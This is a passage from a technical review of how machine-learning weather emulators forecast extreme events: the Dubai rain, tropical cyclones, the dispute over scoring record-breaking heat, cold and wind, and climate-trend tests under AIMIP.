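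*Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared three emulators on this storm. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast peaks above 50 mm five days ahead, in the right place and within 6–12 hours of the right time. GraphCast forecast more than 40 mm eight days ahead, and AIFS did about as well. FuXi forecast about 25 mm five days ahead and 44 mm one day ahead. ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the storm accurately.

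Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways an emulator could have forecast the heavy rain in Dubai. In extrapolation, it extends what it learned from weaker rain around Dubai to heavier rain. In translocation, it applies what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere. The Dubai storm was a mid-latitude cyclone of a familiar type in an unusual place. The southerly wind and the humidity at 850 hPa were each within the local range, but together they moved more moisture north than in any earlier storm there. Between 20°N and 50°N, many storms of this type had brought as much moisture and rain, and the wettest had produced 126 mm in 12 hours.

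To look for translocation, Sun and colleagues first computed the gradient of GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast for Dubai with respect to the model's inputs. The gradient was largest near Dubai but extended from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific, and they suggest that this reach could help GraphCast learn from distant storms. This is weak evidence, because weather over the Pacific cannot affect rain in Dubai within six hours, and such sensitivity would be a fault in an ordinary gradient test. Translocation also does not require long-range sensitivity. GraphCast applies the same small networks at every point of its mesh, so training on a storm over Florida adjusts the same weights that produce the forecast for Dubai. Sun and colleagues mention these shared weights as another possible mechanism.

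In their second test, they fine-tuned GraphCast on 2008–2017 data in which they had capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 15 mm per six hours, or 30 mm per 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged. GraphCast's forecast for the 2024 storm then fell from more than 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm. The model still forecast the circulation correctly, and its average accuracy over 72 forecasts from 2024 barely changed.

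This shows that the original forecast did not depend on Dubai's rainfall record. It is weaker evidence against extrapolation, because the capped data contain a false rule that mid-latitude storms stop at 30 mm however much moisture they carry. Even a network that had learned the general physics of rain would have learned that rule too. Deleting the strong storms, as in the hurricane experiment, would remove examples without adding wrong ones. Sun and colleagues agree that retraining from scratch would be the unambiguous test, but it was too expensive for GraphCast.

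### Where other regions stop helping

Translocation needs a similar storm somewhere in the record. The winter storms in the noTC data were deep enough, but they worked differently from tropical cyclones and did not help. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) likewise concludes that translocation may succeed when good analogues exist elsewhere. No such analogue exists for a storm stronger than any of its kind on Earth, or for a combination of heat and moisture that the present climate has never produced.

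Emulators can also underestimate a storm when their training data include stronger ones. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest mid-latitude cyclones of 2020–2023, which had peaks of about 90–100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts gave 30–60 mm, although its training data included storms with up to 126 mm. Choosing events because they were extreme makes almost any forecast look too weak, and this problem also affects studies of record heat and wind. But GraphCast and FuXi also produced too few very heavy totals across all forecasts for April 2024.

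Sun and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to smoothing, which is worse in FuXi. FuXi's one-day forecast for Dubai exceeded the local rainfall record and its five-day forecast did not, so the network could produce such amounts but stopped doing so as the lead time grew.

Smoothing degrades the rain in a flood forecast more than the large-scale flow behind it. For the July 2023 floods in North China, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* cites a study that ran a regional physics-based model with Pangu-Weather's forecast at its boundaries. Forecasts of 400 mm of rain were useful up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the boundaries came from GFS, the US weather service's global physics-based model.

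### Weak winds in familiar storms

Emulators can underestimate winds even in storms well within the training range. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined Storm Ciarán, which struck north-western Europe in November 2023. The emulators reproduced the storm's general structure, including the two regions of strong wind that such storms develop. But Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet V2 underestimated the strongest winds by 6–8 m/s, and the paper raised the question of whether emulators were failing to reproduce the balance between wind and pressure.

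The weakness persists in long runs. Wang and colleagues compared simulated cyclones over the North Atlantic and Europe, six to 18 months into each run, with those in ERA5. SFNO, Aurora and AIFS produced 60–84% as many cyclones as ERA5 and 41–58% of the area of strong wind. FourCastNet 3 (FCN3), with the hydrostatic correction, produced 99% of both. FCN3's probabilistic training again explains part of the difference, because deterministic emulators underestimate cyclone winds even in forecasts of up to ten days.

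For tropical cyclones, *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (2024) concluded that forecasters could use the emulators' tracks directly but would need to correct their intensities. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues also describe good tracks but storms that are too weak. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen and Turner (2026) added a simple correction to AIFS Single and matched the best operational forecasts of wind and pressure from 12 hours to seven days ahead, including for storms that strengthened rapidly. An emulator's output can therefore contain much of the information needed to forecast intensity even when its winds are too slow.

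Newer ensemble emulators do not smooth in the same way, but their storms are still weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them, GenCast, FCN3 and FGN (the design behind WeatherNext 2), on 178 tropical cyclones. For storms in 2025, FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did in about 90% of cases. However, according to Chalumeau and colleagues, *TCBench* (2026) found that a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the emulators it tested.

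FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. Google had fine-tuned both emulators on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger storms than ERA5, but the emulators' storms were still closer in strength to ERA5's.

Chalumeau and colleagues then compared each storm's strongest wind with its lowest pressure. They used ranks instead of raw values so that a model would not be penalized for making every storm too weak. The rank correlation was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses. FGN's training objective scores each variable at each place separately and does not directly reward a match between wind and pressure, so the network must have learned the relationship another way.

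This partly answers the question about Ciarán, but the test is loose because it checks only whether deeper storms have stronger winds. A forecast could pass this rank test and still violate gradient-wind balance, which requires the wind to fit the slope of the height field at each distance from the centre.

### ExtremePhysBench

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, looked at the inside of storms in more detail. Their benchmark covers 820 extreme events from 2022–2025, including 125 tropical cyclones that reached land. It calculates physical quantities from the forecast and from ERA5, and converts the difference to a score:

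q = 100 exp[−(E/S)²]

E is the root-mean-square error and S is a fixed tolerance for that quantity. A perfect match scores 100, and an error equal to the tolerance scores 37. For the cyclone-specific quantities, the benchmark measures each storm around its own centre, so an error in the storm's position does not lower these scores.

| Model | Cyclone score | Winds around the core | Outflow aloft | Warm core |
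|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 62 | 87 | 44 | 83 |
| GraphCast | 61 | 83 | 43 | 86 |
| SFNO | 59 | 82 | 43 | 81 |
| Pangu-Weather | 58 | 80 | 44 | 83 |
| FengWu | 58 | 70 | 44 | 79 |
| FCN3 | 54 | 82 | 29 | 78 |
| GFS (physics-based) | 42 | 63 | 21 | 76 |

Each quantity has its own tolerance, so scores are safer to compare within a column than across a row. FengWu had the best average over all types of event but the weakest core winds of the six emulators. Such differences may not show up in standard error measures. For the cyclone Meari, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast differed by at most 10% on each of 15 such measures, but by 9.5 points in their physics scores.

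The low score for GFS does not show that emulators represent storms more physically. The benchmark scored forecasts against ERA5, which the emulators started from, while GFS started from its own analysis. When Wang, Liu and colleagues scored GFS against that analysis, its cyclone score rose by about nine points to 50, which is still below every emulator. The scoring may explain much of the remaining gap, because the score is a squared error of derived quantities and the double penalty still applies. The double penalty would also explain why FCN3, which keeps more fine detail than SFNO or Aurora, comes last among the emulators.

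### What failure to extrapolate proves

Training compares a network's output with the data only where there are data, so nothing makes a network trained only on weak storms continue the trend to stronger ones. Many functions fit the growth of Category 1–2 storms equally well but differ widely below 988 hPa, and the training objective does not favour the one that matches the laws of physics. The noTC networks show that FourCastNet did not learn that function from weaker storms alone. They do not show that its dynamics are wrong within the range of its data, and the transfer between oceans suggests that it learned something general about tropical cyclones.

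Two details of the experiment may have made the failure worse. Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two maps before each strong storm, because training compares a forecast with the maps that follow. The storms left in the data near 988 hPa are therefore those that did not deepen further in the next 12 hours, and a network could correctly learn from this data that storms stop deepening there. They also added random noise to the inputs during training, which they found essential for stable forecasts. This teaches a network to remove unfamiliar features from its input, such as an unusually deep low. The Full networks received the same noise but had strong storms to learn from. Both details could contribute to the stall near the threshold and the weakening of storms that started below it, but neither explains away the result.

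Five to seven Category 5 storms occur each year, but only 20 in six years met the definition in ERA5, because its grid is too coarse to show their full winds and pressures. Sun and colleagues' comparison is still fair because they trained and tested within ERA5, but a real Category 5 storm lies outside the training data of even the Full networks. Part of the growth in the record also comes from ERA5's corrections towards observations, which a network cannot learn as a law and extend to stronger storms.

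The experiment also tested only one emulator, from 2022. Sun and colleagues expect newer emulators to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but call this speculation. Repeating the experiment with a generative emulator trained on a long simulation whose equations hold at every step would avoid most of these objections.

### Rare events in a simulated climate

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an emulator on 100 years of output from the climate model PlaSim and ran it 50,000 times to estimate how often week-long heatwaves of a given strength occur over France and the US Midwest. PlaSim needs little enough compute that they could also run it 50,000 times to get the correct frequencies. The emulator's estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur every few decades or more often, well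 within the 100 years of training data. Its average temperature and variability were both inaccurate, so emulators can misjudge the frequency of extremes even without extrapolating.

The same emulator was still good at identifying which simulations were heading for a heatwave. Lancelin and colleagues started 400 PlaSim runs in early July and paused them at intervals. At each pause, the emulator forecast how hot each run would become. An algorithm then copied the runs likely to become hottest and stopped others, recording the copying so that it could correct for it when calculating probabilities. This method estimated the frequency of heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years, whereas 400 runs without the emulator's guidance gave accurate estimates only up to about one in 50 years.

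Sun and colleagues propose adding simulated extremes of this kind to the training data, and Hakim and Agrawal suggest adding their altered hurricanes. According to a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), as few as five simulated cases can substantially improve an emulator's forecasts of gray swans, though the release does not quantify the improvement. If so, the networks have already learned most of the dynamics they need and lack only a few examples of events that strong.

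## Record heat, cold and wind: the dispute over scoring

The experiments with removed hurricanes and Dubai's rain depend on a few storms. Records of heat, cold and wind are common enough for statistical analysis, because every grid cell has its own. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted about 249,000 new records over land in 2020. They concluded that HRES forecasts record-breaking weather better than the leading emulators, and that the emulators have a structural problem with extrapolation. Between June and October 2026, four replies challenged the scoring behind that conclusion.

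### Too few records, and too mild

Zhang and colleagues took the most extreme ERA5 values from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each land cell outside Antarctica. They counted any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond those limits as a record. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring cells at once, so the number of separate events is much smaller.

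Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly had lower errors than HRES. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors at almost every lead time, and the gap was widest in the first days. The emulators' forecasts of these records were too mild, and this error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. The error was much smaller in HRES.

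The emulators also forecast too few records. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser 1.5° grid, with records from 1979–2019, and published the counts. The forecasts can be scored against either ERA5, from which these emulators started their forecasts, or ECMWF's operational analysis, from which HRES started.

| Records in 2020 (forecasts two days ahead) | Heat | Cold | Wind |
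|---|---|---|---|
| In ERA5 | 7,754 | 1,084 | 2,676 |
| In the operational analysis | 4,102 | 1,214 | 5,096 |
| HRES forecasts | 5,489 | 1,066 | 4,438 |
| GraphCast forecasts | 3,888 | 562 | 1,210 |
| Pangu-Weather forecasts | 4,728 | 561 | 1,344 |
| FuXi forecasts | 4,616 | 694 | 1,096 |

The emulators forecast 50–61% as many heat records as ERA5 contained, 52–64% as many cold records and 41–50% as many wind records. HRES forecast 134% as many heat records as its own analysis contained, 88% as many cold records and 87% as many wind records. By day 10, FuXi forecast only 19 cold records and 38 wind records.

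Zhang and colleagues interpret the growing shortfall as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Co-author Sebastian Engelke argues that HRES has no such limit because the laws of physics still hold in unobserved states (KIT, 2026, *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events*). All three emulators are deterministic, and Leonardo Olivetti, who was not involved in the study, told Tandon that they belong to an older generation (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). The 2025 preprint, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues), predicted that ensemble emulators would face similar difficulties. In June 2026 the team was testing ensemble emulators and still suspected this was true (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for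 predicting extreme weather events*).

### What selection does to a perfect forecast

A perfect forecast would also show a growing shortfall. Suppose that temperature at some place follows a normal distribution, and measure it in standard deviations from normal. A forecast μ equals the conditional mean and captures 80% of the variance. The observation z is then

z = μ + e, with variance 0.8 for μ and 0.2 for e

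where e is the part that nobody could have predicted. Now pick out the days when the observation was 3 standard deviations above normal. On those days the forecast averaged 0.8 × 3 = 2.4. Most of them were so hot because the predictable part was high and the unpredictable part happened to be high too, and the forecast contains only the predictable part.

On days that reach 3, 4 and 5 standard deviations, the forecast averages 2.4, 3.2 and 4.0. The shortfall grows linearly, from 0.6 to 0.8 to 1.0, although nothing caps the forecast. If the old record were 3, the forecast for the most extreme days would be well beyond it. The forecast also has no overall bias, because on days when it gives 2.4, the outcome averages 2.4. But it predicts too few records, because its standard deviation is only 0.89 and it therefore exceeds 3 about 30% as often as the weather does.

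Van Velthoven and colleagues derive this effect without assuming a normal distribution. For an ideal conditional-mean forecast, the average error on outcomes above a threshold is negative, and raising the threshold never reduces this underprediction. The proof covers one forecast situation at a time, so a curve that pools many places and dates need not follow it exactly. Still, underprediction that grows with the severity of the extreme is not evidence that a model's forecasts are capped.

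Selecting record days explains less about HRES's results. A perfect physics-based run gives one possible outcome, so it adds to μ a random part with variance 0.2 that is unrelated to the real e. On the days at 3 standard deviations, the run therefore also averages 2.4, but its mean squared error is 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the conditional mean. A perfect single run would forecast the right number of records, but its shortfall and squared error on them would be no smaller than a perfect emulator's. HRES had a smaller shortfall and a lower squared error than the emulators. Either it forecasts extremes too readily, which a test on record days alone never penalises, or it had better information about those days, or the emulators fall short of a perfect conditional mean.

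Zhang and colleagues ran two checks for the selection problem. First, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational data, using only cases in which both forecasts exceeded the record, whether or not a record was then set. HRES still had the lower error. Second, they shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by the same multiple of their standard deviation and counted hits and false alarms at each setting. This can compensate for forecasts that are always too mild, yet HRES still did better than the three emulators at every lead time. This is stronger evidence than errors on record days. However, Zhang and colleagues scored the emulators against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis, and the comparison depends heavily on that choice.

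### Scores that count false alarms

Scoring only the record days encourages exaggeration. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a record has a 10% chance of falling each day, always forecasting 10% gives an average score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while always forecasting 100% gives 0.9, which is ten times worse. On the record days alone, the 10% forecast scores 0.81 and the 100% forecast scores 0, the best possible score. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. A score is proper if, on average over all days, no forecast can beat the true probabilities.

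Developers train several ensemble emulators on the CRPS, which is a proper score. It adds up the Brier scores for the probability of exceeding every possible threshold, such as 30 °C or 31 °C. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up only the thresholds beyond a chosen value, such as the local record. For an ensemble forecast, the calculation first replaces every value below the record, forecast or observed, with the record itself. It then applies the usual CRPS formula, which is the members' average error minus half their spread.

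Take a record of 40 °C and four forecasts of 38, 39, 41 and 42 °C, which become 40, 40, 41 and 42.

- If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the score is 2.25 − 0.44 = 1.81.
- If it reaches only 38 °C, which counts as 40, the score is 0.75 − 0.44 = 0.31, a penalty for the false alarm.

An ensemble that stays below 40 °C would score 3 in the first case and 0 in the second. The ensemble that gives an even chance of a record therefore does better on average only if a record follows more than about one in five such forecasts.

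### Recalibrated forecasts

A deterministic emulator gives no probabilities, so Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, derived them from its past performance. For each grid cell and lead time, they paired the 702 forecasts of 2020 with their outcomes. They then fitted a distribution of outcomes to each forecast value, requiring that a higher forecast never imply lower outcomes. If 37 °C usually followed when GraphCast forecast 35 °C, the recalibrated forecast centres on 37 °C. They did the same for HRES and scored all the distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS.

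On monthly records, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, including pressure and rainfall as well as temperature and wind, and for every kind of record and lead time. For values in the top 1% of the local climate, FuXi was the most informative model in 28.2% of combinations of place, variable and lead time, GraphCast in 26.3% and HRES in 19.3%. The emulators' mild forecasts therefore contained at least as much information as HRES's about which days would be extreme.

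The recalibration, however, supplies the missing intensity with hindsight. Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions on the same year that they scored, and each distribution can contain only values that occurred in that year, so a forecast can include a new record only if that record was in the fitting data. In a separate test, they fitted distributions for Pangu-Weather and HRES on 2018–2019 and applied them to 2020. The ranking largely held for the most extreme 1% of values, but the loss from not having hindsight generally grew with the threshold. The method measures potential skill and provides little evidence of whether an emulator can itself produce a temperature that nobody has recorded.

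### Three scores, three rankings

In October, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied competing scores to the same forecasts in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*. Zhang, the second author, also led the original study. For 708 start times in 2022, they compared HRES with versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora that start from the operational analysis, and scored all four against that analysis.

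Scored by squared error on record days only, HRES was generally the best at every lead time, as in the original study. With recalibrated forecasts, HRES did best at short lead times but no longer consistently beat the emulators, and Aurora and GraphCast overtook it on cold records at longer lead times. On the third score, a threshold-weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES was far worse than every emulator at longer lead times.

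Their counts over all lead times explain the reversal:

| Model | Heat records missed | Cold records missed | Wind records missed | Heat, cold and wind records forecast per record observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 49% | 62% | 1.52, 0.95, 0.99 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 94% | 96% | 0.37, 0.10, 0.18 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 70% | 91% | 0.60, 0.48, 0.27 |
| Aurora | 73% | 65% | 90% | 0.38, 0.45, 0.15 |

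HRES missed fewer records but raised more false alarms. About 65% of its forecasts of record heat were wrong, compared with 29% of Aurora's. The threshold-weighted squared error penalises false alarms more than misses. If the record is 40 °C, forecasting 39 °C when 41 °C occurs adds 1 point, while forecasting 41 °C when 39 °C occurs adds 3. False alarms made up 65–86% of HRES's total error on this score. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the score arguably favours emulators trained on squared error, just as scoring only record days favours models that forecast many extremes.

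They also split the score into how much information the forecasts contained and how well their values matched the outcomes (calibration). The four models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information, with Pangu-Weather slightly behind, and differed mainly in calibration. For heat, HRES's lower error on record days therefore comes at least partly from forecasting too many records. That explanation does not work for wind, because HRES forecast almost exactly as many wind records as occurred.

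### Ensembles and record heat

Comparing an ensemble emulator with a physics-based ensemble avoids the mismatch between a conditional mean and a single run. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. It also corrects ECMWF's ensemble with a standard regression, fitted for each grid cell on 2018–2019 data, because forecast centres rarely issue raw output.

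In three-day forecasts of record heat, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 24% relative to the raw ECMWF ensemble, compared with 21% for WeatherGen and 14% for the regression. The emulators' advantage shrank with lead time, from about 30% at 12 hours to 14–18% at five days for the hottest 1% of values.

Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that exceeded every member of an ensemble, which a forecaster relying on that ensemble would have missed. These made up 39–45% of records for ECMWF's ensemble, 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than any ECMWF member had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier, while the emulators, especially WeatherGen, gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

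The emulators' probabilities were also reliable. The ratio of records observed to records expected from the forecast probabilities was 0.97 for WeatherNext 2 and 1.48 for ECMWF's ensemble, which therefore forecast too few records. After the regression, the ensemble's ratio was 0.72, so it forecast too many.

These results contradict the prediction that ensemble emulators would also fail on records, at least for heat, but they do not show that the emulators model heatwaves better. The regression adds no atmospheric dynamics, yet it improved the Brier score by more than half as much as the emulators did and missed as few records (9–16%). Much of ECMWF's disadvantage therefore came from a surface temperature forecast that was biased and had too narrow a spread. Some of these events were also not new to the emulators. Wessel and colleagues defined records from data up to 2017, whereas WeatherNext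 2 had trained on data up to 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues.

Wessel and colleagues also explain why HRES does well on record days. It was hotter than the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in over 80% of records, which they attribute to a single run not shrinking towards the mean. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a run drawn from the same distribution as the ensemble should be hotter than the ensemble mean only about half the time, even on record days. The difference more likely comes from HRES's finer grid and its unperturbed starting state, which is taken from the same analysis that serves as the truth.

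### Further beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested more extreme events, comparing ECMWF's ensemble with four emulators for 2022: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They defined records from 1979–2021, which avoids the overlap with WeatherNext 2's training data. They then raised the threshold in steps, measured in standard deviations of each month's yearly extreme.

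Scored against ERA5, all four emulators beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time. Two days ahead, they improved the threshold-weighted CRPS by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. By day 10, the gains had narrowed to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For heat, the gains were larger further beyond the record. At two standard deviations past it, they were 55–62% on day 2 and 26–46% on day 10.

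For wind, by contrast, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on ECMWF's ensemble by 16–19% at the record threshold two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were also about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage throughout.

For heat records forecast two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain over ECMWF's ensemble came from days when no record was set. Correctly giving records a low probability on those days takes skill, but WeatherNext 2 was no better than the ensemble when records were set. At two standard deviations beyond the record threshold, the ensemble forecast heat records about eight times too often, so much of the emulators' growing advantage comes from the ensemble's false alarms. Only 28 heat cases were that extreme, counting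 each grid cell and time separately, and many probably belong to the same heatwaves.

### Which dataset counts as the truth

Wessel and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble predicted too few heat records, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted far too many deep ones. The studies differ in grid, threshold and the dataset they treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used the operational analysis, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5.

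ERA5 and the operational analysis often differ on where records fell, even when both are compared with the same earlier records from ERA5. On Wessel and colleagues' grid, ERA5 has 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and the operational analysis has 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. ECMWF produced the operational analysis with a newer version of the IFS and a much finer grid than it used for ERA5. In the tropics, the hottest land temperatures in the operational analysis are about one standard deviation lower than in ERA5. Some continental heatwaves that stand out in ERA5, such as the one in India and Pakistan in March 2022, are therefore weak in the operational analysis.

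Van Velthoven and colleagues showed what this does to the original comparison. They kept the same 2020 forecasts and the same events, the records in ERA5, and changed only the dataset used to measure the error:

| Typical error on ERA5's records, two days ahead | Against ERA5: HRES | Against ERA5: emulators | Against operational analysis: HRES | Against operational analysis: emulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
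| Heat (K) | 2.27 | 1.42–1.48 | 0.87 | 1.40–1.49 |
| Cold (K) | 2.51 | 1.91–2.26 | 1.25 | 1.69–1.70 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.50–1.60 | 1.16 | 1.43–1.53 |

For record heat and cold, the model that started from the dataset used as the truth scores better. Changing the dataset also reverses the ranking for errors over all weather, so the reversal is not specific to records. The same reversal appears in Zhang and colleagues' check on records that both models forecast, where GraphCast has the lower error for heat against ERA5 and HRES has the lower error against the operational analysis. For wind, HRES did better on observed records with either dataset.

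Ensemble emulators are just as sensitive to which dataset they are scored against. Against the operational analysis, the three trained only on ERA5 had temperature scores 43–61% worse than ECMWF's ensemble over all weather two days ahead. WeatherNext 2, which Google had fine-tuned on the operational data, scored 31% better than ECMWF's ensemble. For heat records, the three mostly did worse than ECMWF's ensemble at the record itself but regained the lead further above it.

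Weather stations provide only a partly independent check, because both datasets incorporate their measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with 5,778 stations, using each station's own record. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours, when it was night over most land, and by 19% at 84 hours. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. About half of the station records still exceeded every member of the emulators' ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ECMWF's ensemble. The emulators therefore do better on record heat, but by less than the comparison with the operational analysis suggests.

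### Local records and new physics

Two parts of the original claim still hold. Deterministic emulators forecast too few records and make them too mild, so a forecaster who takes their output literally will miss dangerous weather. Wind also remains a weakness. HRES had lower errors on observed wind records with either dataset as the truth, and some ensemble emulators lost their advantage in the far tail. This fits emulators' weak winds in cyclones, although a 1.5° grid and two values a day are too coarse to show much about gusts. The evidence on ensemble heat forecasts goes against a cap on what the emulators can forecast, and the growing shortfall does not establish one.

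Good scores on records are also limited evidence that an emulator has learned the physics. Zhang and colleagues count a case as outside the training data when one variable breaks its previous record for a single grid cell and calendar month. The United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time in July 2022, but such heat is ordinary in July in much of the subtropics. A January record may also be an unremarkable temperature for the same place in April. An emulator may therefore be able to use what it learned from hot days in Spain to forecast one in England, as with the translocated rain in Dubai.

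Zhang and colleagues also cite an argument that, with enough variables, almost every new state lies outside the range spanned by past ones. By that definition, emulators extrapolate even in successful forecasts, and the difficulty does not begin when a local record is broken.

A harder test would use only events more extreme than any comparable event anywhere in the training data, such as heatwaves hotter than any in a similar climate, soil and season. The hurricane experiment comes closer because it removed strong tropical cyclones in every ocean from the training data. None of the four replies distinguishes these events from other records. They also score each place separately, so their scores cannot show whether an emulator got the temperature right by simulating the processes that cause a heatwave, such as sinking air, hot winds and dry soil, or by raising its forecast wherever the large-scale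 pattern resembled past hot days.

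## Climate trends and the response to carbon dioxide

A ten-day forecast depends mainly on its starting state. Over decades, the climate depends instead on external conditions such as sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight and the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂). Climate scientists therefore test atmospheric models by giving them several decades of observed sea temperatures and letting them run freely. Individual storms in such a run will not match the real ones, but the land should warm and the winds should shift about as much as they actually did.

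An emulator can match the historical record either because it has learned how the atmosphere responds to a warmer sea or because it reproduces its training years when given similar inputs. Only the first kind of emulator would work in a climate that nobody has observed. Training does little to favour that kind, because the objective measures accuracy over hours or days, and the warming over such short periods is tiny. Land in ERA5 warmed by 0.96 K between 1981 and 2014, or about 0.00002 K per six-hour step.

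### Eight emulators, one record of sea temperature

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight emulators from six groups on the same task. The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) copies a test that climate scientists have applied to physics-based models since 1989. The groups trained their emulators on ERA5 for 1979–2014 and ran each one five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024. Observed sea temperature and sea ice were the only inputs that changed from year to year. The test period was 2015–2024, although one emulator, DLESyM, had trained on data up to mid-2016.

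The protocol deliberately leaves out CO₂ as an input. CO₂ concentration rises every year, so a network can use it to identify the year and learn when particular events happened, such as a strong El Niño. But sea temperature rose along with CO₂, so an emulator without CO₂ as an input can attribute the direct effects of CO₂ to sea temperature, as Henn and colleagues acknowledge.

Most of the emulators reproduced ERA5's average climate better than GFDL-CM4, a physics-based model, which is unsurprising because they were trained on ERA5. Most also had slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4 in the response to El Niño. The training years contain several El Niños and La Niñas to learn from but only one long warming trend, and the emulators' results differed on that trend. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather emulators followed the faster warming of 2015–2024 fairly well, while ACE2.1-ERA5 (from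 the research institute Ai2), cBottle-1.3 (NVIDIA) and MD-1.5 (University of Maryland) warmed too slowly.

### Land warming

*Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era*, by Baxter and colleagues, compares these trends with those of physics-based models given the same sea temperatures. It also includes physics-based runs that keep greenhouse gases and aerosols at pre-industrial levels, so that only sea temperatures and sea ice change.

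| Runs | What changes over the years | Land warming, 1981–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | – | 0.96 K |
| Physics-based models | Sea, greenhouse gases, aerosols | 0.90 K on average, range 0.63 to 1.06 K |
| Physics-based models, pre-industrial gases and aerosols | Sea only | 0.60 K on average |
| Eight AIMIP emulators | Sea only | Range −0.28 to 1.18 K |
| ACE2-ERA5 | Sea and CO₂ | Comparable to physics-based models |
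| ACE2-ERA5, CO₂ fixed | Sea only | None |

The ranges span the 5th to 95th percentiles of all runs pooled. MD-1.5, which steps forward a month at a time, accounts for the negative end. Without it, the emulators' range is 0.26 to 1.24 K, still more than twice as wide as that of the physics-based models. ACE2.1-ERA5 barely warmed. The ArchesWeather runs warmed, but partly through abrupt jumps that began in the stratosphere at random times between 1981 and 1994.

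Most comparisons use ERA5's warming of 0.96 K as the target, but the only warming signal the emulators receive is sea temperature. If the physics-based models are right, sea temperature accounts for about 0.60 K, so an emulator that matches ERA5 from sea temperature alone is warming too much. The 0.60 K estimate is rough because it comes from only seven runs.

### Patterns right, amplitudes weak

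The emulators agreed with one another on winds about as closely as the physics-based models did. Most reproduced the southward shift of the Southern Hemisphere's summer jet stream. Theory links this shift to a growing temperature contrast between the subtropics and the pole at jet level, but ACE2.1-ERA5 and ArchesWeatherGen shifted the jet without increasing that contrast.

Simulated regional changes had the right pattern but were too weak. Since 1981, a chain of alternating northward and southward winds has strengthened over the North Atlantic and Europe in summer. The trend in an index of its strength is 3.70 m/s in ERA5, −0.91 to 2.22 m/s in the emulators, and −0.96 to 1.81 m/s in the physics-based models. No run of any model reached ERA5's value. The emulators' Matsuno–Gill pattern over the Pacific was also too weak, and weaker than in the physics-based models.

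Some researchers attribute the physics-based models' weak European trend to an underestimated response to aerosol pollution. The emulators' training data reflected any effect aerosols had on the winds, but the emulators had no aerosol input to link to that effect. Baxter and colleagues conclude that training an emulator on data that contain a trend is not enough to make it reproduce the trend.

### A cooling without a cause and a memorised cycle

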